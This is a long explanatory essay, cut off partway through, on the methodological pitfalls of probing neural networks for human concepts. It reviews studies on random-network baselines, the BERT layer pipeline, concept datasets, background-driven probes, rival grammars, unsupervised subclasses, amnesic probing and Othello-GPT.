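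The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

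Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a randomised BERT. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. They cite comparable results for other methods, including sparse autoencoders.

Their proposed remedy is a statistical test. The researcher randomises the network B times, repeats the whole analysis on each random version, and calculates

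p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

They used 20 random networks. If none of them matches the trained one, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one does, p = 2/21, or about 0.095, and the finding fails. They tried the test on three probing tasks:

- **Sentiment in film reviews.** Every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish any of them from the random networks. The gap did grow in the later layers.
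- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers passed, and the effects were much smaller than in a comparison with always guessing the commonest tag.
- **The location of places.** Here the probes predicted latitude and longitude from place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The random versions kept the trained embeddings (the list of numbers with which the model initially represents each piece of a word) and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone already predicted location far better than guessing, but the final layers improved clearly on the random versions.

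The second result gives qualified support to template search. A grammatical category passed a much harder comparison, though in fewer layers than it had passed the easier one.

The sentiment result is harder to interpret because, with only 20 random networks, the p-value can't fall below 0.048 however good the trained network is. This version of BERT has 12 layers, and testing each one raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study. The common Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a layer would need a p-value of about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random networks. A layer that fails the test with 20 may still have learned something about sentiment.

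Méloux and colleagues regard their test as a very low bar. They think the deeper problem is that the data often support more than one explanation. They define an interpretability task by the questions an explanation should answer, the forms it may take and the way to measure its errors. If several explanations tie for the smallest error, the choice between them is arbitrary, and the researcher should report them all. They call this framework tentative, and it leaves open which questions to ask. But it shows that beating random networks isn't enough, since two probes could both pass the test and point in different directions.

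### The BERT pipeline again

The claim that BERT's layers follow the traditional order of language processing depends on comparing layers, so neither of these checks tests it directly. Niu and colleagues re-analysed Tenney and colleagues' results along with a 2019 study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, which placed surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Niu and colleagues thought both studies were limited to "observational confirmations of what they sought to find".

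Jawahar and colleagues had probed each layer for ten properties: two surface properties, such as sentence length; three syntactic ones, such as the depth of the parse tree; and five semantic ones, such as tense. Niu and colleagues took the best layer for each property and calculated Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two orderings. τ is positive when most pairs of properties fall in the predicted order, negative when most are reversed, and zero when the two groups are equal in number.

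τ was 0.596 with all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. Across the 15 possible pairings of a syntactic task with a semantic one, the syntactic task peaked in a lower layer 8 times, in a higher layer 3 times and in the same layer 4 times. When Niu and colleagues forced every task into a layer of its own, the count was 8 lower and 7 higher, and τ was 0.049. The surface tasks do come first, but there is hardly any evidence that syntax comes before semantics. Tense and number also arguably belong to syntax, a point that one of the paper's reviewers raised and Niu and colleagues accepted.

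Across Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks, the correlation with the pipeline order was weak for the centre of gravity (r = 0.319, p = 0.44) but very strong for the expected layer (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005).

The expected layer is a poor guide to where a task is located, though. If every layer of a 24-layer network improves the score on a task by the same amount, the expected layer is 12.5, although nothing in particular happens in the middle of the network. If another task gets half its improvement at layer 1 and the other half evenly across all 24 layers, its expected layer is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 12.5 = 6.75. The measure puts the second task earlier, but the real difference is that its improvement is more concentrated in one layer. In the actual data, every task had its largest single-layer improvement in the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in the first.

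Niu and colleagues therefore measured how unevenly each task's improvements were spread across the layers, ignoring depth. This measure correlated with the pipeline order almost as strongly (r = −0.869, p = 0.005). They conclude that the evidence for the pipeline is inconclusive at best. It fits equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information more evenly spread. Only the cautious form of this conclusion seems right to me, because eight tasks are too few to choose between the two accounts. The re-analysis removes support for the pipeline but doesn't show that BERT lacks one.

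The pipeline was also a doubtful template. According to Niu and colleagues, the pioneers of machine translation tried to carry ambiguity from one stage of analysis to the next. The strict pipeline became popular only around 1980, and its supporters were soon describing it as a convenient abstraction.

Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc, which shows which words it relies on as well as which layers. At each layer, a small network takes the activations for the whole sentence and gives each word a weight. The weighted sum of the activations summarizes the sentence at that layer. A second set of weights combines the summaries from all the layers, and a classifier predicts the label from the result. Tenney and colleagues had used the same layer weights for every sentence, whereas GridLoc's weights can change from sentence to sentence. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc from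 20 random starting points and recorded a result for each of 30 rounds of training, which gave 600 results per task.

Syntax and semantics again did not separate by layer (τ = 0.134), and the probe's preferred layer was unstable. When the task was to detect swapped words, the standard deviation of the preferred layer across sentences was 2.16 layers when the probe was trained from one starting point and 0.78 from another, so someone who trained only one probe could have reported either figure.

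The probe's choice of words was much steadier, and it made linguistic sense. The probe relied on the verb or its ending to predict tense, on the subject noun to predict the subject's number, and on the conjunction between clauses to detect whether they had been reversed. It usually picked the same word at every layer.

Tree depth was the exception. For this task, the probe gave prepositions the most weight at layer 3.2 on average, and nouns at layer 7.3. The labels contained only tree depths, so the probe can't have learned parts of speech from them. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT does have linguistic knowledge. The evidence would be more convincing alongside the same analysis of an untrained BERT, since prepositions are a small set of words that a probe might recognise individually. Even so, the finding fits the pipeline badly, because nouns and prepositions belong to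 the same level of the traditional analysis.

### The choice of labelled images

Searches for visual concepts depend on which photographs someone has labelled. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters by explaining one scene classifier twice, once with labels from ADE20k and once with labels from Pascal. Both datasets are part of the Broden collection, which Network Dissection uses.

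They first explained the network's predictions as weighted sums of labelled concepts. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, the most important were plaything and road. They also used Network Dissection to label 123 units with both collections, and 60 of the units received very different labels. One unit was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

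They also compared the directions that Kim and colleagues' method found for 32 concepts using ADE20k with those it found using Pascal. The average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was only about 0.08, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the classifiers used to find the directions worked reasonably well on their own collections.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in what they show. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images but 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. They recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data. In a space with many dimensions, very different directions can separate the same images, so the low similarity doesn't prove that the two directions track different things. But it does mean that "the network's direction for *dog*" may not refer to anything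 definite.

They also found that the concepts were generally harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. If a network recognises bedrooms by first recognising beds, then "bed" should be easier to learn than "bedroom". They trained linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on the activations of an image network and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. For a collection of bird photographs, the figures were 2.3 and 65.9 per cent. One method explained "bathroom" (43.3) by five concepts that all scored lower: toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6).

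Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if the concepts it uses are easy to learn. This seems too strict, because a network could combine several unreliable detectors into a reliable one. For example, a majority vote of five independent cues, each right 70 per cent of the time, is right about 84 per cent of the time. Still, the finding undermines the idea that the network identifies the objects and then works out the room from them. It may recognise the room from its overall look, and the objects may correlate with the prediction only because bathrooms contain toilets.

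### Probes that detect the background

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this kind of correlation directly. They trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object from the activations of ResNet50, a standard image network, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. There were far more activations than images, so a linear probe could separate the training images perfectly for every concept. It could normally do the same for arbitrary labels, so only accuracy on new images is informative.

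They then trained a second probe for each object without showing it the object at all. For horses, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train an ordinary horse probe.
2. Run it on images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a new probe to separate those 50 images from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test the new probe on whether it can detect real horses.

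Averaged over the 148 objects, the ordinary probes were right 81 per cent of the time and the new ones 74 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The new probes were trained without the object, yet they kept about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over chance. The two probes' directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which are found in the same room.

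Some of this similarity follows from the procedure, because the second probe learns from the first probe's mistakes. Those mistakes may also include animals that look like horses, in which case the second probe has learned something about horses after all. In a test less open to these objections, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept the objects in the test images but replaced the backgrounds with random ones. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83 to 55 per cent, barely above chance. An artificial background could also disturb the network, but the accuracy of probes trained on outlines of the object fell only from 63 to 59 per cent, so this disturbance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

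A control task wouldn't have caught this problem. Pasture correlates with horses but not with arbitrary labels, so a pasture detector would have high selectivity. Comparison with an untrained network might not have caught it either, because the trained network may well have learned to represent pasture. These checks can show that a probe has found something real in the network, but not that its label is right.

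### From human performance to human concepts

People accept weak evidence of this kind more easily if they already expect networks to have human concepts. Freiesleben traces this expectation to the argument that networks must share our concepts because they do the same tasks as we do. Supporters of this argument often add that particular parts of the network, such as single units, represent those concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers often scrutinise directions found without labels, because someone has to work out what they represent, but rarely question directions found with labels.

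Freiesleben largely accepts that networks do these tasks well. Little theory guarantees this, but strong evidence supports it when new data resemble the training data. It is also plausible that people use concepts for the same tasks, though he leaves aside how they store and process them. But people's use of concepts would show only that one way of doing the tasks involves concepts.

We can conclude that networks share these concepts only if there is no other way to do the task, and there usually is. A network could get the same score by telling sweaters from shoes by their shape, by laces and pleats that people notice, by a fine texture that people ignore, or by the backgrounds of the product photographs.

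Freiesleben finds evidence on both sides. Networks trained for one task often adapt well to another, so they can't have learned only accidents of their training data. This shows that their features are reusable, but it doesn't show that they match human concepts. He also cites Kim and colleagues' concept directions, which suggested that one network relied on the colour red to identify fire engines. *Probing the Probes* makes that evidence look weaker. Freiesleben anticipated the problem, noting that if the only orange objects in a set of examples are basketballs, the direction for "basketball" may represent orange.

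Conversely, networks can tell apart some images that people can't. Adding imperceptible noise to a picture of a panda can make a network classify it as a gibbon. Freiesleben draws on Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who argued that networks use patterns that people don't, and that these patterns reliably predict the right answer on new images. If so, a network could perform as well as a person by using patterns that no human category describes.

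The claim that single units represent the concepts has the least support. Freiesleben notes that up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane" in Network Dissection. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the affected classes by only about 8 per cent on average. He takes this as evidence against the units representing the concept, but it could also mean that the concept is spread over many units that can substitute for one another. He expects that removing all 37 would do little damage, but this is a guess. A better reason for doubt is that discouraging units from specialising in particular classes during training sometimes improves a network's performance, so a network does not need specialised units to do the task well.

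The argument doesn't prove that networks must share our concepts, but they may still share some. Researchers need to test for each concept in each network.

### How far controls can repair the search

Most of the remedies keep the template. A control task changes the labels, an untrained network changes the weights, and a second collection changes the images, but the researcher still looks for nouns or horses. There is also evidence for some of the categories. Parts of speech in BERT's middle layers passed the comparison with random networks. ResNet50's direction for "dog" is contaminated, but it has some connection to dogs. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved the network's activations along it, the scores for dog breeds rose about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for most unrelated classes.

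Better probes help as well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues designed probes that give a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image, which leaves far fewer numbers to fit. This made ordinary probes slightly more accurate on both normal images and ones with random backgrounds. Combining it with object outlines gave the best accuracy on random backgrounds, but that was still only 61 per cent, so controls are better at exposing false matches than at producing true ones.

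Some of the advice is also hard to follow. Few image collections have detailed concept labels, as Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers can rarely choose one that resembles the network's training data.

A control for correlated cues works only for the cues that a researcher suspects. Random backgrounds expose a car probe that detects roads. The probes trained on outlines relied less on roads, but images that strongly activated the car probe suggested that it was responding to shiny metal. Shiny metal lies inside the car's outline, so a probe that detects it can do well with any background. To catch that mistake, the researcher would need to test the probe on other shiny metal objects, such as kettles.

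## Comparing human categories with the network's own

The controls in the previous section test a category that the researcher has already chosen. Researchers can also use a probe to test which of two rival grammars for the same sentences the network fits better, or they can give the probe no categories and see which ones it finds.

### Two ways to draw a sentence tree

Linguists disagree about parts of the parse tree, including how to analyze "The dog has chased the cat from the room". Universal Dependencies (UD), a widely used annotation scheme, connects content words directly, so "chased" is the top of the tree, "room" attaches to "chased", and "from" attaches to "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) places function words such as "has" and "from" higher in the tree, so "has" is the top, "chased" attaches to "has", "from" to "chased", and "room" to "from". In both trees,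 "the" attaches to "room". The longest chain down from the top therefore has two links in the UD tree and four in the SUD tree.

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues fitted the structural probe to both kinds of tree in 13 languages. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a multilingual version of BERT, and measured the percentage of words the probe attached to the right head.

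UD fitted better on average. In BERT, its lead was 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points when the probe used a weighted blend of all the layers. For Italian and Japanese, the lead was 10 points or more. For Basque, Finnish and Turkish, SUD fitted better in some layers, mostly the lowest and highest. The evidence on Turkish is confusing because the paper lists it as an exception but also reports scores of 52 for UD and 43 for SUD.

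Kulmizev and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the gap. Cutting every language's training data to the size of the smallest collection hardly changed it. SUD trees were also not harder to learn in general. Full parsers, which also adjusted BERT's weights, attached 89.9 per cent of words correctly with UD and 89.6 per cent with SUD, an insignificant difference.

The shape of the trees mattered much more. SUD trees are taller than UD trees, and UD's lead was larger in languages where the height difference was greater (a correlation of 0.82). BERT may represent flatter trees more readily, or the structural probe may work poorly on tall trees, since it needs distances between activations to match the number of steps between words in the tree. The parser results don't distinguish between these explanations, because the parsers changed BERT and didn't depend on the probe's geometry.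 The choice of grammar shifts the result by a few points on average, and the shift may come from the probe.

### Three lists of semantic roles

The choice of theory can also change where a category seems to be located in a network. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) compares three schemes for labelling semantic roles. In "Mary bought a car", Mary has the numbered role Arg0 in PropBank, Agent in VerbNet, and Buyer in FrameNet, a role that exists only in situations of buying. The same English sentences had 5 PropBank roles, 23 VerbNet roles and 189 FrameNet roles.

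They used edge probing, as Tenney and colleagues had, but with a simpler classifier and separate layer weights for the verb and for the word whose role the probe had to predict. On English, the probe was 96 per cent accurate for PropBank, 94 for VerbNet and 92 for FrameNet. The choice of scheme made little difference to accuracy, even though FrameNet had almost 40 times as many labels as PropBank.

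The probes for the three schemes differed in which layers they used for the verb. For the word that fills the role, all three relied mostly on the layers that were also useful for grammatical relations. The PropBank probe used those layers for the verb too, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes used lower ones, where a word's identity is easiest to read. This makes sense because VerbNet and FrameNet group verbs by meaning before they assign roles. Labeling Mary a Buyer, for example, requires identifying the verb as one about buying.

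BERT's weights were the same throughout, so the difference came from the labels the probe had to predict. Tenney and colleagues had placed semantic roles in later layers than syntax using PropBank, the scheme most closely tied to syntax. With FrameNet, they would have gotten a different result for the verb.

Even a single annotation scheme can give different results in different languages. The layer weights for German PropBank resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet rather than those for English PropBank. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trace this to the German labels, which came from a FrameNet-style collection and kept the numbering consistent within each group of verbs. Layer weights are shaky evidence, as Niu and colleagues showed, and accuracy on German was only 59 to 73 per cent. But the explanation is plausible, and the contrast is a good reason to check how annotators applied a category before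 treating its name as a definition.

### A probe that invents subclasses

In both of these studies, linguists still supplied every category. *Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) withheld most such categories from its probe. Its method, latent subclass learning, trains the probe on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase is a named entity (a name, date, quantity or similar expression). The probe must sort the positive cases into subclasses, which are called "latent" because the training labels don't include categories such as person, place or date.

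An ordinary yes-or-no probe computes P(yes | x) = σ(w·x), where x is the list of activations, w is a list of fitted weights, and σ(z) is the squeezing function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Latent subclass learning gives each of N subclasses its own weights W_i:

P(yes | x) = σ(log Σ_i e^(W_i·x))

If S is the sum, this equals S / (1 + S). Suppose a phrase scores 2, 0 and −1 on three subclasses. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, so S is 8.76 and the probability that the phrase is a named entity is 8.76 / 9.76, or about 0.90. The phrase goes into the first subclass because its score there is the highest. Michael and colleagues allowed 32 subclasses.

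The probe could answer the question correctly while putting everything into one subclass. To discourage this, they added two terms based on entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread. For probabilities p_i,

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

This is 0 when one subclass has all the probability and log N when all N have equal shares. Write C(x) for the probabilities that the probe gives to the subclasses for input x. The two terms are

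L_be = log N − H(average of C(x) over a batch of inputs)

L_ie = average of H(C(x)) over the batch

Training minimises the probe's ordinary error plus 1.5 times each term. The first term is small when the batch uses many subclasses about equally, and the second is small when each input belongs clearly to one subclass. Both are needed because a probe that gave every input a 1-in-32 chance of each subclass would minimise the first term without sorting anything, and a probe that put every input in the same subclass would minimise the second.

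The agreement score, called B³, compares the invented subclasses with the annotation. For each item, precision is the share of its subclass that has the same annotated label, and recall is the share of that label's items that are in the same subclass. After averaging both over the items, the score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a probe divides 100 people into two subclasses of 50 and includes nobody else, each subclass, measured against the full group, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

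The trial runs on named entities in the large version of BERT show the effect of the two terms. "Effective subclasses" is e raised to the entropy of the subclass sizes, so eight subclasses count as 8 if they are equally common and as fewer otherwise. "Spread per input" is the effective number of subclasses over which the probe spreads its probability for a typical input.

| Probe | Effective subclasses | Spread per input | F1 | Accuracy on yes or no |
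|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 2.85 | 1.45 | 0.41 | 96% |
| First term only | 4.78 | 31.23 | 0.27 | 96% |
| Second term only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 93% |
| Both terms | 7.00 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 88% |
| Trained on the annotated types | 8.58 | 1.88 | 0.87 | 94% |

The annotation itself has 9.71 effective types. Putting every entity into a single subclass scores 0.23, so that is the baseline for F1.

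### People, dates and small numbers

In the main experiments, the overall F1 for named entities was 0.50 for both BERT and ELMo, but the two models did well on different types:

| Annotated type | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

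ELMo's score for people is striking because the training labels never separated people from other entities. BERT's subclasses tended to group people with countries, cities and nationalities. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent people less distinctly because it splits rare words, including many names, into pieces.

They repeated the subclass probe on BERT's context-free embeddings. F1 fell to 0.26, barely above the baseline, so BERT's subclasses depend on context. They report no such comparison for ELMo, which builds its word representations from characters, so spelling may account for some of ELMo's success with the category of people.

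They attribute the very low scores for events, laws and languages to a lack of specialised world knowledge. The method may also contribute. Its first term rewards subclasses of similar size, which puts types that are rare in the text at a disadvantage. If a few languages end up in a large subclass with other names, their precision will be close to zero even if BERT represents languages well.

The annotators had separated ordinals ("third") from cardinals ("three"), but both models' subclasses grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with the ordinals and kept larger cardinals apart. A supervised probe would almost certainly have missed this grouping, because it would have learned the annotators' division from its training labels.

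For semantic roles, BERT's probe produced 18.7 effective subclasses and ELMo's 22.4, compared with 8.7 in the PropBank annotation. Much of the extra division was within the main numbered roles, which is reasonable because Arg0 covers buyers, givers and many other kinds of participant that FrameNet would separate. However, the subclasses also mixed different PropBank roles. For Arg0 in BERT, precision was 0.52, so on average only about half of the items in an Arg0's subclass were also labeled Arg0.

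The method also seems to encourage splitting. When Michael and colleagues ran it on coreference, where the annotation has only one positive class, it produced 13 to 16 effective subclasses for every model that used context. Some of these may be real distinctions, but the annotation has no finer labels to check them against. For dependency relations, though, the method found 11 effective subclasses in BERT where the annotation has 23, and it tended to group subjects and objects together as arguments of the verb.

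### Reading the gap with the supervised probe

The supervised probe scored 0.87 on named entities in BERT, and the best subclass probe in the same trial scored 0.48. This difference does not measure how much of the match the labels created, because it could be just as large if BERT represented every entity type perfectly well. Supervised probes can still fit weak patterns in a large set of activations, and Michael and colleagues give this as a reason for withholding the labels.

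One reason is that the subclass probe can do its task accurately without finding entity types. Without the two entropy terms, it reached 96 per cent accuracy on the yes-or-no question using fewer than three effective subclasses. The activations may contain the information that separates dates from people, but that information may contribute little to separating entities from other phrases. The entropy terms force the probe to use more subclasses, which lowers accuracy by 8 points, but they don't specify which divisions to make.

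F1 also penalises any departure from the annotation, even one that is not a mistake, such as grouping "three" with "third" or dividing a broad role into sensible parts. This can make the scores misleading. For semantic roles, BERT's context-free embeddings scored 0.26 and full BERT scored 0.24, although by another measure the subclasses built from the context-free embeddings contained almost no information about the roles. Those embeddings scored well because they produced only 2.8 effective subclasses, which keeps recall high.

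Michael and colleagues describe their test as high in specificity but low in power. A subclass that matches a familiar category is strong evidence that the category is prominent in the activations, while the absence of a match is weak evidence against it. ELMo's 0.81 for people is therefore stronger evidence than BERT's 0.01 for languages. The probe also depended partly on human categories, since someone had to decide what counts as a named entity before the probe could find subclasses.

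### Clusters compared with many lists

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) also dropped the yes-or-no question. The researchers collected the activations of about 25,000 different words, each in up to ten contexts, from seven models. At every layer, an algorithm started with each occurrence of a word as its own cluster and repeatedly merged similar clusters until 1,000 remained. The researchers then compared the clusters with a long list of human categories and counted a match if agreement was at least 90 per cent.

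Between 43.6 per cent of clusters (in XLNet) and 72.4 per cent (in XLM-R) matched something on the list. The list included shared sequences of letters, which makes the higher figure less impressive. These sequences matched up to 48 per cent of clusters, and Sajjad and colleagues say they were especially common in the multilingual models, which cut words into smaller pieces. Parts of speech matched at most about a quarter of the clusters in any model, and two sets of syntactic categories matched at most 7 and 14 per cent.

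Sajjad and colleagues take the low figures for syntax to suggest that the models don't encode the same hierarchy as the human scheme. But each cluster contains individual words, while much of syntax concerns relations between words. The structural probe, which compares pairs of words, recovered a large part of the syntax tree from one of the same models, multilingual BERT. Clustering also tends to reflect whatever varies most in the activations, which is often the word itself.

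A cluster that matches no known category might be a category that linguists haven't named, a mixture of several known categories, or an accident of the clustering. Human labelling can't fully settle which, because it can't distinguish a meaningless cluster from one based on a relation that people can't recognize. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) calls a cluster uninterpretable if a person can't find a relation among its words, but acknowledges that BERT may have learned one that people can't comprehend.

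### A visual feature that was on no list

The best evidence for an unfamiliar category would be a detailed explanation of one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) gives such an explanation for a group of 15 neurons in InceptionV1, an image network. The researchers found the neurons while working systematically through the network's early layers, and say they would not have expected such a feature.

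The neurons respond to a change in spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. Fine texture has a high frequency and a blurred background has a low one. Each neuron activates when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other is smooth. None of Broden's categories describes this, so Network Dissection could at best have mislabeled these neurons.

Schubert and colleagues generated images from random noise, changing the pixels to make a neuron as active as possible. The contrast between fine and smooth appeared every time, even when they set the procedure to produce varied images. They then found the photographs that activated the neurons most. Many showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the feathers of a hummingbird, but others showed brushed metal beside a shiny screen, or the text of a watermark, so the neurons were not simply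 detecting the edges of objects.

Both of these checks are limited to strong activations, which can give a false impression of consistency. A more controlled test used artificial patterns that varied in the angle of the boundary and the difference in frequency between the two sides. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the 15 neurons covered the full circle.

They also examined how the network builds the detectors. The strongest weights from the layer below came from two groups of neurons, one responding to high frequencies and the other to low ones, largely regardless of angle. On one side of the boundary, the high-frequency group increases a detector's activity and the low-frequency group reduces it. On the other side, these effects are reversed. Unlike a label from Network Dissection, this explanation covers how a detector computes its response as well as what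 it responds to.

The next layer appears to use the detectors most often to find boundaries. Of the 20 neurons with the strongest overall connections to them, eight took part in some form of boundary detection. Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all about 30 per cent of the way up the network, so the detectors are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. They didn't test how removing the detectors would affect the network's classifications, so the evidence about how the network uses them comes from the weights.

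Neuroscientists have since found a similar feature in mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* that earlier studies usually tested neurons with gratings or familiar categories such as faces, which built strong assumptions into the search. Instead, they recorded neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs and trained a network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network to design 20 images for each neuron that were as different from one another as possible but should all excite it strongly.

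Ding and colleagues found that many neurons have a receptive field (the part of the image that affects a neuron) with two parts. One part responds to a fine texture even if the texture shifts, and the other needs a particular smoother pattern in a fixed place. When they showed the designed images to 500 of the neurons in living mice, the average response was 75 per cent of the response to each neuron's single best image. The model had predicted 85 per cent. The researchers think these neurons may help detect object boundaries.

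The mouse neurons match those in InceptionV1 only partly, because they require a specific pattern on the smoother side as well as a difference in frequency. Still, a feature missing from the standard lists need not be unique to artificial networks, since vision science may not have described it yet.

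## Whether the network uses the category

Most of the evidence so far concerns what researchers can read from a network's activations, which may include information that the network never uses. Suppose a network computes its output as 3h₁, and another activation, h₂, is 1 for nouns and 0 for all other words. A probe can identify every noun from h₂, but setting h₂ to zero does not change the network's output.

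### Removing parts of speech from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses grammatical categories when it predicts words. Their method removes a category from the activations and measures how much worse the predictions become:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the category, such as part of speech, from the activations in BERT's last layer.
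2. Subtract whatever part of the activations lies along the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new classifier can do no more than one point better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the remaining activations to the stage that predicts words, and measure its accuracy.

The procedure usually needs more than one round. For 12 broad parts of speech, it took 22 rounds and removed 264 of the 768 dimensions. Losing a third of the dimensions might damage the predictions whatever those dimensions contained, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The category matters to the predictions only if removing it damages them more than removing random directions does.

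In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its predictions were right about 94 per cent of the time before any removal. All the figures below except the dimensions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Dimensions removed | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
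| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The evidence is strongest for parts of speech. For the broad categories, removing random directions lowered accuracy by about 4 points, while removing the categories themselves lowered it by 32. When Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back and retrained the prediction stage, accuracy recovered fully, so the procedure doesn't seem to have destroyed much else that mattered. They also conclude that BERT uses dependency relations, but the evidence is much weaker. Removing 738 random directions was enough to reduce accuracy to 12 per cent, so the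 targeted removal could not lower it much further.

Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer are the clearest example of information that is readable but unused. A probe found them there far more often than guessing would, yet removing them slightly improved the predictions. Removing them from the middle layers did some harm when BERT had to predict a hidden word. BERT may use phrase boundaries in the middle layers and still carry them to the last layer, where they no longer have a use.

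A category can also matter more for some words than for others. With the word hidden, removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. In some sentences the prediction changed from "and" to "rotate", or from "of" to "say". This makes sense because English has few conjunctions, so knowing that the hidden word is a conjunction almost determines it, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands of candidates.

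Elazar and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. When the word was visible, the damage was greatest at layer 11 of 12, although the BERT pipeline study had placed parts of speech in the early layers. The results don't directly conflict, because the pipeline study measured where the information is easy to read, not where removing it does the most damage. After a removal from any of the first seven layers, probes could recover most of the information from later layers. Removal at layer 11 may be so damaging partly because only one layer remains to restore the information.

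The procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find, and it may also remove properties correlated with the category. Elazar and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as precise causal claims about parts of speech.

### Othello-GPT and the colour of the discs

A more informative test is to change a category's value and check whether the output changes exactly as the hypothesis predicts. Board games suit this test because their rules determine what should change.

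In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The transcripts listed only the square chosen at each turn. The network had to learn to predict a legal next move from these lists, without being given the board or the rules.

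After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network ranked an illegal move first only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was only 0.02 per cent on games it could not have seen.

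The network could follow the rules by keeping track of the board, so Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with at most 79.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.3 per cent for similar probes on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reached 98.3 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but that this representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

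Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and changed only the labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Their results show the lowest and highest accuracy across the layers:

| Probe | Labels | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
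| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Own, opponent's, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

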